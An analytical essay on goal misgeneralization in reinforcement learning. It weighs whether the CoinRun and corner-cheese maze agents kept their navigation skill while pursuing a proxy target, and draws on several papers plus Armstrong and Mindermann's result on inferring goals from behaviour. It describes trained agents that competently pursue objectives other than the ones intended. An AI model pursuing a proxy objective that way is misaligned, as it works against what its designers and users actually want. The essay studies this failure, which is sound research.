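# Whether competent navigation to a proxy target shows competence at reaching the intended target

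## The experiments and the inference drawn from them

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded it for. The best-known demonstrations use two simple video games. In one, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. In the other, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the coin or the cheese, the agents generally still went skilfully to the old place. The usual interpretation is that the agents had learned the wrong goal but did not lack ability. This interpretation depends on inferring, from an agent's skill at reaching the old place, that it could have reached the moved object.

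### Reinforcement learning and generated levels

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment (here a game) and receives a number, the reward, which depends on what happens. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In these games the policy is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move. Over millions of moves, training adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. If running to the right and running to the coin earn the same reward on every training level, the reward does not favor either habit.

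An agent that practises on a single level can succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Researchers therefore often use procedurally generated levels, where a program chooses each level's layout, obstacles and scenery from a random seed and can produce an endless supply. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 such games. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels looked competent until the experimenters shuffled the sequence, which revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. With varied levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they scored as well on unfamiliar levels as on familiar ones.

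The training distribution determines which levels appear in training and how often. An ordinary test uses new levels from the same distribution. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the coin game, CoinRun, for tests of this kind. A more demanding test, called an out-of-distribution test, changes the distribution to include situations that were absent from training, such as levels where the coin has been moved.

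### The coin and the cheese

Both experiments come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The researchers changed where the rewarded object lies in two Procgen games.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the character starts at the far left and must get past deadly saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a single coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The standard game puts the coin at the far right, and Langosco and colleagues kept it there for training, next to a wall at the end of every level. For the test, they moved it to a random reachable spot. The trained agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles on the way.

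In the maze game, a mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 squares to find one piece of cheese. The standard game places the cheese at random, so the experimenters changed the training mazes to put it always in the top-right corner, then tested the mouse in mazes with randomly placed cheese. The mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. This behaviour is easy to interpret because the mazes, generated with Kruskal's algorithm, have no loops, so exactly one route leads from the mouse to the cheese and exactly one to the corner. At the square where these routes part, called the decision square, the mouse has to turn off towards the cheese or carry on towards the corner.

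In both games, the intended target is the object the agent was rewarded for reaching (the coin or the cheese). The proxy target is the place or direction that coincided with it in training (the right end of the level or the top-right corner). A moved target is an intended target put somewhere other than its training position. The paper contains two other experiments, one with coloured shapes and one with keys and chests, but in neither was a fixed place the proxy for an object.

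Langosco and colleagues trained both agents the same way, on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy shifts at each update. That is ten times as many levels as Procgen agents needed to perform as well on unfamiliar levels as on familiar ones, so too little variety in the layouts is unlikely to explain the results. The feedforward network had no memory and chose each move from the current frame alone, so a coin that had left the screen could no longer influence it. The network also stayed fixed during the test, so the agent could not learn from the coins it missed.

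Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agents, too, typically passed a coin in the middle of the level and went on to the end. This counts against the explanation that the original agents did not turn back for the coin because they had no memory and forgot it.

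### Lost skill and wrong goal

An agent can do badly in a new situation because it no longer acts competently, which is called a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun in the slides for their conference talk. They change the contrast of the picture that the agent receives, so its input no longer resembles what it trained on. The agent then fails outright, and nobody would describe it as pursuing some other goal.

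Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it round the obstacles with no trouble and received repeated penalties, which was goal misgeneralization.

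The CoinRun agent with a moved coin is much more like the agent with the misleading partner than the one with the upside-down picture. It does something difficult well. Whether that settles the matter depends partly on definitions, since Shah and colleagues, unlike Langosco and colleagues, require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

### The inference in steps

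Langosco and colleagues write that the CoinRun agent's "capability for solving the levels generalizes" while its goal of collecting coins does not. Later work has kept this interpretation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites CoinRun as a case in which the agent learned "go to the end of the level" instead of learning to collect the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example involving a mouse, a maze and a corner, and defines goal misgeneralization as learning a policy that retains its capabilities but behaves as if it pursued the proxy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes an agent that behaves competently, "but toward the wrong objective".

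Applied to the moved coin or the moved cheese, and written out in steps, the reasoning is as follows:

1. On test levels, the agent reaches the proxy target well.
2. Reaching the moved target needs the same skills as reaching the proxy target.
3. So the agent could have reached the moved target.
4. So its failure to reach the moved target is a failure of goal and not of capability.

The first premise, line 1, is hardly in dispute, because the test levels contain the same saws, chasms and corridors as the training levels, and the agent gets through them. The second premise, line 2, is open to question, because the mouse's trip to the corner does not directly show that it can reach a piece of cheese in some dead end on the left.

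Reaching the proxy target and reaching the intended target take many of the same skills. The character has to time its jumps and the mouse has to follow corridors in either case. But to reach a moved target, the agent must also find the object wherever it appears in the picture and choose its moves according to the object's position. Training never required this. An agent could collect every coin in training by staying alive and running right, and every piece of cheese by working out the route to one corner. A coin on a ledge may require a jump that no obstacle forces on the character. A piece of cheese off the route to the corner requires a turn at the decision square that would have been a mistake in every training maze. The trained network may still be able to do these things, because a network can learn more than its task demands, but finding out requires examining the network.

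The two diagnoses are close, as one sentence in the original paper shows. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and competently goes to the wrong place. Taken literally, this agent lacks something it needs to fetch the coin, yet the paper uses it as an example of a failure that is not one of capability. The wording may just be loose. "Could" in line 3 is also loose, since it may mean with the network exactly as it stands or after a little further training.

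### Why the answer matters

Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can bring about arbitrarily bad states of the world. The game with the coloured spheres illustrates this difference on a small scale. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, while competently following the misleading partner led to a heavily negative score. The concern also applies outside games. Brown and Young point out that developers train today's most advanced AI systems in several stages, some of them reinforcement learning, and then use those systems in situations that training did not cover.

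The remedies differ too. The usual remedies for poor play on unfamiliar levels are more training levels, larger networks and techniques that discourage memorizing. In the 2018 CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that several such techniques raised scores on new levels, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and masking random patches of the picture. These remedies leave the coin at the right end of every training level, so training would still reward running right, even with a million more levels.

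Abdel Sadek and colleagues put this point mathematically. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do clearly worse than the best possible on the true goal, as in a maze where the cheese is away from the corner. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Ordinary training optimizes average reward, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and in practice gets within some margin ε of the maximum. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that always heads for the corner can still fall within that margin. In the experiments with the coin and the corner cheese, α was zero, so even perfect training would not have ruled out either proxy goal.

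Their remedy is to train against regret. For a policy π on a level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum runs over all possible policies π′. It measures how far the policy falls short of the best possible play on that level. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the largest shortfall, and training works to reduce it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy which comes within ε of the best solution to this problem also comes within ε of the highest achievable reward on any distribution of the levels covered. In their experiments, current methods of this type did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced a mouse that went to the corner.

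Training with the cheese moved would help whether the mouse had never learned to find cheese or could find it and went elsewhere. The two diagnoses differ on whether smaller repairs could work, such as retargeting, which makes a trained network navigate to a chosen place without further training. Retargeting can work only if the network already has some way of steering to places other than the corner. If it has none, the missing skill has to be trained.

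## The case that navigation skill carries over to the intended target

Moving the coin changes where the reward is but not how the game works. Langosco and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". The dynamics are the rules by which the game responds to a move, such as how far a jump carries the character, which squares a wall blocks, and what happens when the character touches a saw. An agent that gets through levels it has never seen must have learned a good deal about these rules, which are the same for every destination. On this view, an agent that can reach the end of the level already has the knowledge it needs to reach a coin halfway along.

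The variety of the training levels, which Langosco and colleagues name as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, strengthens the argument. The mouse finds the corner in mazes it has never seen, so it must work out its moves from the picture. If it can do this for one destination, it plausibly has most of what it needs to reach another.

Those who accept the inference see CoinRun as an especially clear example, because the agent visibly keeps its skill while it ignores the coin. On levels with a moved coin, Langosco and colleagues count a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They exclude runs in which it dies or gets stuck, so in every failure they count, the agent also navigated the level successfully.

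### The skills that a moved target requires

The argument is easier to judge when the skill is broken into parts.

| Skill | Does the agent show it on the way to the proxy target? | Does the moved target require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping over chasms and saws | Yes | Yes, for those that come before the coin |
| Dodging enemies | Yes | Yes, for those that come before the coin |
| Jumping to a ledge | Only where the way to the end demands it | Only if the coin lies on a ledge |
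| Following corridors | Yes | Yes |
| Turning off at the decision square | No | Yes, if the cheese is off the route to the corner |
| Steering by the position of the coin or cheese | No | Yes, unless the object happens to lie on the agent's path |

In CoinRun, the overlap is larger than it looks from the table. To reach the end of the level, the character must pass the horizontal position of any coin placed along the way and clear every obstacle before it. In their version, Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin there until it landed on a solid surface. An agent that runs to the end can miss the coin only by passing above or below it. To collect it, the agent needs at most a well-timed jump or a different choice between an upper and a lower path.

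The routes to the two targets overlap less in the maze. Beyond the decision square, the path to the cheese runs through corridors that the mouse never enters on its way to the top-right corner. But the same program generated those corridors, and winding routes to the corner often take the mouse left or down for a stretch, so each step towards the cheese is of a familiar kind.

Neither trip shows that the agent can steer by the object, and none of the other skills can substitute for this one. However, another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent of the same type can learn it. They trained this agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding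 cases where the red line lay on the way.

If the designers had wanted lines and not gems, going to the gem would be a failure, but probably not one caused by poor navigation. The agent could evidently steer to an object anywhere in a maze. We still have to infer that it could have steered to the red line, but this is a smaller inference than in the case of the cheese, since only the line's color differs from training. However, the agent had this skill because its training put the line in a different place each time, unlike the coin and the corner cheese.

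### Tests in which the agent still earns the reward

In some other experiments, the agent does what its designers rewarded during the test, but also does something useless. Inferring that it can reach the intended target then requires much weaker assumptions.

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests from a Procgen game called Heist. The agent moves through a maze, picking up any key it reaches and opening any chest it reaches while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

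In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. If it still opened every chest, the detours only delayed the reward. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 100 steps late was worth about 90% as much. Occasionally, however, the agent left chests unopened because it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen.

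Here the agent performs the intended act during the test. It opened chests even after it had collected the last key in the maze. Pursuing keys alone does not easily explain this, although it would lead an agent to open some chests in passing, because a chest opens whenever the agent comes across it with a key. Langosco and colleagues describe these later openings but do not count them. They report that average reward was much lower in the test than on the training mazes, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the number of chests an agent can open is limited by the supply of keys in training and by the number of chests in the test.

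Monster Gridworld, from Shah and colleagues, has a similar structure. Its 14×14 board starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and a collision with a monster costs 1 point unless the agent holds a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so running away is not enough. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

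Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. Monsters are almost always on the board during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a board without them. In the 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. Those trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields they no longer needed and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps almost eliminated the difference.

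The published curves of results over an episode show the 25-step agents eating some apples as well as collecting too many shields. Shah and colleagues list "collecting apples" among these agents' capabilities, next to collecting shields and dodging monsters, and describe the mistaken goal as collecting apples and shields. The agents may have eaten some of the apples only because they lay on the way to a shield. But apples were the only source of positive reward in training, and the agents' input showed the whole board, so it is reasonable to conclude that these agents could collect apples and gave them too little priority.

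Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown letters, in which the computer requests each letter's value before giving the result. Then they gave it sums with no unknowns. For 6 + 2, the model first requested the value of 6 and, once given it, correctly answered 8. All three transcripts they print for sums without unknowns end in the right answer. The model could plainly do the arithmetic, and its mistake was to start with a pointless question.

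### Following a misleading partner

The agent in the game with the coloured spheres shows more navigational skill than any of these, but much less of what the intended task requires. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained it to watch a partner visit the spheres in the right order and to reproduce that order after the partner has gone. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters, then gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent may follow it in either direction. With five spheres there are 24 cyclic orders, two of which earn the reward, so a random guess is right one time in twelve.

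Getting from sphere to sphere is difficult in itself. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the work by the same team, describes pillars too tall to jump over and 16-metre bars that the agent has to jump over or, more rarely, crouch under. Shah and colleagues tested the agent with the misleading partner in 32-by-32-metre worlds containing both kinds of obstacle and five spheres. For comparison, they also paired the agent with a partner that knew the order and with one that moved at random, using 100 random seeds for each pairing.

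Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this agent: traversing the environment and imitating another agent. The agent displays both when it follows the misleading partner. They give the intended goal as "navigate to rewarding points". To achieve that with such a partner, the agent would also have to abandon the partner in response to the first penalties, then find the right order by trial and error. They describe this as the ideal behaviour and point out that the agent receives its past reward as an input, so in principle it has the information to detect the mistake. But they do not list finding the order as a capability, and they describe no test in which the agent had to find it without a guide.

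Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022), who built the agent, did run such a test. They report that the agent "cannot solve the task" when the partner is absent, and they illustrate this with the path it took in a single episode. They describe the check as qualitative.

A broader estimate can be worked out from the measure that the makers used to control the difficulty of training. Let E be the expert partner's score, and let A_full, A_half and A_solo be the agent's scores when the partner is present throughout, for the first half, or not at all. Their measure of cultural transmission, CT, is

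CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

Rearranged, this is

CT = (A_full + A_half)/(2E) − A_solo/E.

If the agent does not outscore the expert, the first term is at most 1, so A_solo/E is at most 1 − CT. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* analyzes a stage of training at which CT averaged at least 0.80. At that stage, the agent alone therefore earned on average no more than about a fifth of what the expert earned on the training tasks used for this measurement.

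The training method explains why. In a small, flat world with four spheres, Bhoopchand and colleagues found that an agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the order of the spheres, and finally to find the order by experiment, after which it did better than its partner. When they trained the agent in the harder worlds, they kept raising the difficulty so that watching the partner stayed worthwhile. According to the 2022 account, they deliberately avoided the final stage because they wanted to study imitation. Another agent, trained without a partner, learned to stay away from the spheres.

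This case therefore counts against the inference. The agent reaches the proxy target with great skill but very probably lacks something it would need for the intended task in the same situation. The failure alone does not quite prove this, because an agent that has learned to follow a partner has nothing to follow when alone and might not search even if it could. The agent in the small world also suggests that further training can supply the missing skill. That matters under Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts an ability as present if a little tuning brings it out.

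### How CoinRun compares

Keys and Chests and Monster Gridworld support the position best because their training, unlike that of CoinRun and the corner maze, separated the rewarded object from the proxy. An agent that only fetched keys or shields would have earned nothing, so it also had to reach chests or apples to earn reward. When it opens a chest or eats an apple in the test, it is using a skill that training already rewarded. In CoinRun, by contrast, training rewarded reaching a coin only at the end of the level.

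The CoinRun agent sometimes collects a moved coin, but this is weaker evidence than an opened chest because the agent passes close to the coin on most runs anyway. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent earned nearly the same reward, which suggests that it had been running into coins by chance. An accidental hit shows that the character can survive as far as the coin and that a jump can reach it, but not that the agent can direct its jumps at a coin. Similarly, a mouse that reaches cheese lying on its route to the corner has not shown that it can turn off that route to get it.

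In CoinRun, there is good evidence that the agent's skill at running, jumping and dodging carries over. The claim that it could also steer by the coin is still an inference from those skills, and the spheres experiment shows that such an inference can be wrong.

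## The case that the skill is specific to the target it was learned on

The opposing view is that the agent learned to reach one particular target rather than to navigate in general, and that much of what it learned may be useless for reaching anything else. If so, its failure to fetch the moved object is at least partly a failure of capability, however well it reaches the object's old location.

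No single author argues for this whole position. Langosco and colleagues supply the main experiment, although they interpret their results as failures in the agent's goal. The theory comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which is about inferring what humans want. The argument about mazes relies only on arithmetic and the fact that the mazes have no loops.

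### What a moved coin demands

To fetch a moved coin, the agent has to notice it, which training never required. The agent must then leave the route it would otherwise take, for example by jumping where there is no chasm or saw. If the coin lies on a ledge overhead, the agent may have to stop running to avoid overshooting it. If it has already passed the coin, it must go back left.

Training gave the agent no reason to stop for a coin or go back for one. The coin was never behind the agent, and the episode ended as soon as the agent touched it. An agent that would have kept running right past the coin therefore earned the same reward as one that was aiming for the coin and would have stopped there.

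### The permeable wall

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early online account of the experiments, suggested that training favored running to the end of the level because this is simple to describe as an action, "move as far right as possible." An agent that follows this rule moves right wherever it is. An agent that seeks the end wall moves right when the wall is to its right and left when the wall is to its left. The two behave identically in training because the wall is solid and the character can never get past it.

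Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish heading for the wall from simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it kept moving right and passed through.

Langosco and colleagues compared this behaviour with the output of the network's critic. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates help determine which moves training makes more likely, but they play no part in choosing moves after training. In the typical episode the researchers plot, the critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent walked on to positions where the estimate was lower. They point out that if the actor had generalized in line with the critic, the agent would have stayed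 at the wall or returned to it. They conclude that the actor learned "move right" while the critic learned to give high estimates near the wall.

The actor and the critic share the layers that process the picture, so some part of the network encodes the position at the wall. But the agent's moves do not depend on that position in the way they would if the agent were seeking it.

An agent that seeks a place must choose its moves by comparing its own position with the target's, so the rest of its skill might still work if the target were replaced. A "move right" rule contains no target to replace. An agent following that rule would be skilled at clearing obstacles while moving in one direction, and it would reach the end of the level only because levels end on the right.

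With no exceptions in 114 trials, the true rate of exceptions is unlikely to be above about 3%, provided the trials are independent. The interpretation is less certain, because pressing right is also how a character stays at a solid wall, so an agent seeking the wall might slip through a permeable one by accident. It would then have to turn back from a position it had never occupied in training. Langosco and colleagues mention a tall, left-facing wall as a possible target, and that wall is behind a character that has passed it.

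However, this alternative does not support the inference. If the agent was seeking the wall and did not return to it, it failed to go back to a target it had just passed, which is one of the skills that reaching a moved coin can require. If it was only moving right, it has not shown that skill either. Those who reject the inference can accept Langosco and colleagues' description of "move right" as a goal that the agent pursues competently, because competence at moving right does not include competence at going to a chosen spot.

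### A maze without loops

jbkjr and Langosco gave the same explanation for the maze, but a commenter objected that finding the top-right corner seems considerably more complex than always moving right. The 2022 paper lists the corner as a location that the agent learned to seek and "move right" as a direction. The distinction is reasonable, because no fixed direction will take a mouse through a winding maze. In the maze, then, the opposing position needs a different argument.

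*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* points out that only one path joins any two squares of a maze without loops. The mouse's routes to the cheese and to the corner therefore never rejoin after they split at the decision square. A maze has at most one such square, and none if the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

Suppose the route to the cheese is 19 moves long. The first 12 moves are also the start of the route to the corner, and they end at the decision square. The other 7 lead along a side branch to the cheese. A mouse that always makes the best move towards the corner will also make the best first 12 moves towards the cheese. At the decision square it continues towards the corner, so it never enters the branch.

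If the mouse started inside the branch, it would still not reach the cheese, because the only way from there to the corner leads back through the decision square. On each of the six squares between the decision square and the cheese, it would move away from the cheese. Its policy is therefore right on the first 12 of the 19 moves to the cheese, or 63%, and wrong on the last 7.

If the routes to the cheese and the corner share s moves, and the cheese is b moves along its own branch, the policy is right on a fraction s/(s + b) of the moves but fails whenever b is at least 1. With 99 shared moves and the cheese one step off the route to the corner, the mouse would be right 99% of the time and still never get the cheese.

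The same problem arises when the mouse chooses its moves with some randomness. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, score a route of n moves by the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the network assigns to them:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

This lets them compare routes of different lengths. Suppose the mouse in the example assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the 12 shared moves and 0.05 to each of the 7 moves along the branch. The ordinary average of these probabilities is 0.62 and the geometric mean is 0.32. But the probability that the mouse walks straight to the cheese is the product of all 19 probabilities, which is about 4 in 10 billion. A mouse can therefore score moderately well on the average move and have almost no chance of completing the route.

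The example shows that shared moves are poor evidence that the mouse can reach the cheese, but it does not show that the mouse cannot. A mouse that could reach the cheese but preferred the corner would make the same 12 good moves and then the same wrong turn. Both kinds of mouse behave identically on the shared stretch, so only their behaviour from the decision square onward could distinguish them.

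The network has no memory, so the mouse must choose each move from the current picture alone and cannot rely on an earlier decision to enter the branch. This makes the branch harder to follow. If the mouse has learned only which way leads to the corner, it must make seven moves in a row that go against what it learned.

### How a maze skill could serve one destination

A simple method called dead-end filling shows how a network could solve unfamiliar mazes but only for one destination. A program finds a dead end, fills it in as far as the nearest junction, and repeats. It never fills the starting square or the target, so in the end only the route between them remains. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network, different from the mouse's, that seems to have learned roughly this method.

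If the program always exempts the top-right corner, it can solve every loop-free maze for that corner. It will also fill in a branch that has cheese at the end, because that branch is also a dead end. The same program could find the cheese if it exempted the cheese's square instead. On this model, whether the skill is specific to the corner depends on whether the choice of exempt square is built in or can change with the picture. The mouse's trips to the corner don't show which is true, and Langosco and colleagues do not identify the method their mouse uses.

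Studies of a related network give mixed evidence. The network was trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in a 5×5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues found that it sometimes went to cheese placed elsewhere, but *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that some of its internal signals for direction often pointed towards the corner instead.

A maze skill can also depend on features of the training mazes that are unrelated to the target. Knutson (2025) studied networks that can spend more computation on harder problems and found that a model trained on mazes without loops failed to generalize to mazes with loops. Dead-end filling has a similar weakness, because it doesn't remove loops and so can leave more than one route. This is only indirect evidence about the mouse, because adding loops changes the maze's corridors and moving the cheese does not.

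### Why behaviour does not separate skill from goal

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a more general reason for doubt. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π (the agent's behaviour), so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. An observer who knows only π has to work out both p and R.

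"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses an "indifferent planner", which ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The same construction applies to an idealized mouse that always goes to the corner. Each row of the table describes a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour in every maze.

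| Planner | Reward | Description of the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best route to whatever earns reward | Reaching the corner | It has the skill but the wrong goal |
| Goes to the corner, whatever earns reward | Reaching the cheese | It has the right goal but lacks the skill |
| Goes to the corner, whatever earns reward | None | It has a habit and no goal |
| Makes the move with the highest immediate reward | Making the moves it actually makes | Each move is its own goal |
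| Makes the move with the lowest immediate reward | Avoiding the moves it actually makes | It always does the opposite of what it wants |

The top row is the usual interpretation of the experiment, and the second row is close to the opposing position. The bottom three rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's examples of degenerate descriptions, which fit the behaviour perfectly but do not explain it.

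Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the degenerate descriptions. Each of these is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest description that fits. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also gives a description of about the same complexity, with the opposite goal.

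They also contend that a sensible description of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases are numerous and irregular. This part of their argument does not carry over to the mouse, because "takes the shortest route and wants the corner" is a short description. Simplicity therefore does not count against the usual interpretation here, but it does not single out that interpretation either.

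More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Watching the mouse in more mazes could improve our predictions of where it will go, but we still could not tell whether it has the wrong goal or lacks a skill. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar problem in economics, where the theory of revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose, but people can fail to achieve an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

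They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must share some of these assumptions. For the mouse, the relevant assumption is that a planner good at finding one place is good at finding others. This is almost exactly the premise that reaching the moved target needs the same skills as reaching the proxy target. On this view, the experimenters assumed the premise before the experiment and did not learn it from the results.

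### What further experiments can add

The same difficulty came up in a discussion of how to measure robustness, or how well a system holds up in new situations. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed two scales, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal, but acknowledged that neither had an obvious measure. A commenter asked why two scales were better than one if a policy does not divide into a planner and a reward function.

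Another participant replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown only that such a division requires additional assumptions, not that it is impossible, and that in practice we have additional information all the time. We can often tell whether a person is failing through incompetence or because they want something else. With an AI system, we can also run experiments, such as fine-tuning it (training it a little further).

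The same participant gave an example of a clear capability failure. Robots that plan by searching through possible movements often do badly in new surroundings because the search cannot find a plan that earns a high reward. Engineers wrote the reward function, so nobody has to infer it from the robot's behaviour. The mouse's network has no separate component that specifies a goal in this way.

The reply is good because the theorem concerns only the policy, and a trained network is more than its policy. Two networks can make the same moves in every maze, yet differ internally and respond differently to further training. Suppose one mouse learns to fetch moved cheese after a few dozen extra mazes, while another needs as much training as it originally took to learn mazes. We could reasonably say that the faster learner already had most of the skill.

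This still depends on an assumption about how much further training brings out an existing ability and how much it teaches a new one. But that assumption is easier to defend than the one that skill at reaching one place implies skill at reaching another, and it suggests experiments whose results could go either way. The available retraining results do not quite answer the question. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, but they trained these agents on such levels instead of fine-tuning a finished agent.

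Another commenter, William_S, proposed measuring capability separately by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a new system to do equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps this takes. Applied to the mouse, the method would measure how hard it is to learn to reach the corner, which is not in dispute, but not whether the mouse could reach the cheese. It also begins by inferring a reward function from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be ambiguous.

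### The skills that do transfer

Those who hold the opposing position have to concede that some skills do not depend on the target. The location of the cheese does not affect whether a neighbouring square is a wall, so there is no reason to expect the mouse to start walking into walls in the side branch. Similarly, a saw is just as deadly wherever the coin is.

These local skills account for much of the navigation. In a plain corridor, walls block two of the mouse's four possible moves, so a mouse that avoids walls can only go forward or back. Most of the seven moves along the branch in the example may involve only this choice. The missing skill could therefore be small compared with what the mouse has already learned, and a modest change to the network might supply it.

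## The case that the finding does not depend on the inference

A third position is that the coin and cheese experiments show goal misgeneralization whether or not the agents could have reached the moved target. Langosco and colleagues define the term by what an agent does in the test, so an agent that goes purposefully to the wrong place and earns little reward meets their definition. Under this definition, the argument does not need the disputed premise that reaching the moved target takes the same skills as reaching the proxy target. It does need that premise under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, so the dispute about skill is partly a dispute about which definition to adopt.

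### Agents and devices

To apply their definition, Langosco and colleagues need a way to tell purposeful behaviour from other behaviour. They use a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

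Whether a mechanical or a goal-based explanation works better depends on the system. If we suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. For a thermostat, "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

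Orseau and colleagues expressed this comparison as a probability. They define a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal together with a roughly rational way of pursuing it. They start with even odds between the two and use Bayes' rule to update on the observed movements. In their test, a triangle moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The calculation favored a device when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, and an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It still favored an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

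### The definition step by step

Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and moves in one run. Langosco and colleagues first ask how probable τ would be if the policy were pursuing some reward function R. They don't know which R, so they average over all the candidates, giving each a prior weight η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).

This is the agent mixture. The device mixture is the same kind of average over mechanical rules d:

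p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

Under the paper's Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the changed environment. With even starting odds, the probability that the policy is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), so the second condition means that this probability is above one half.

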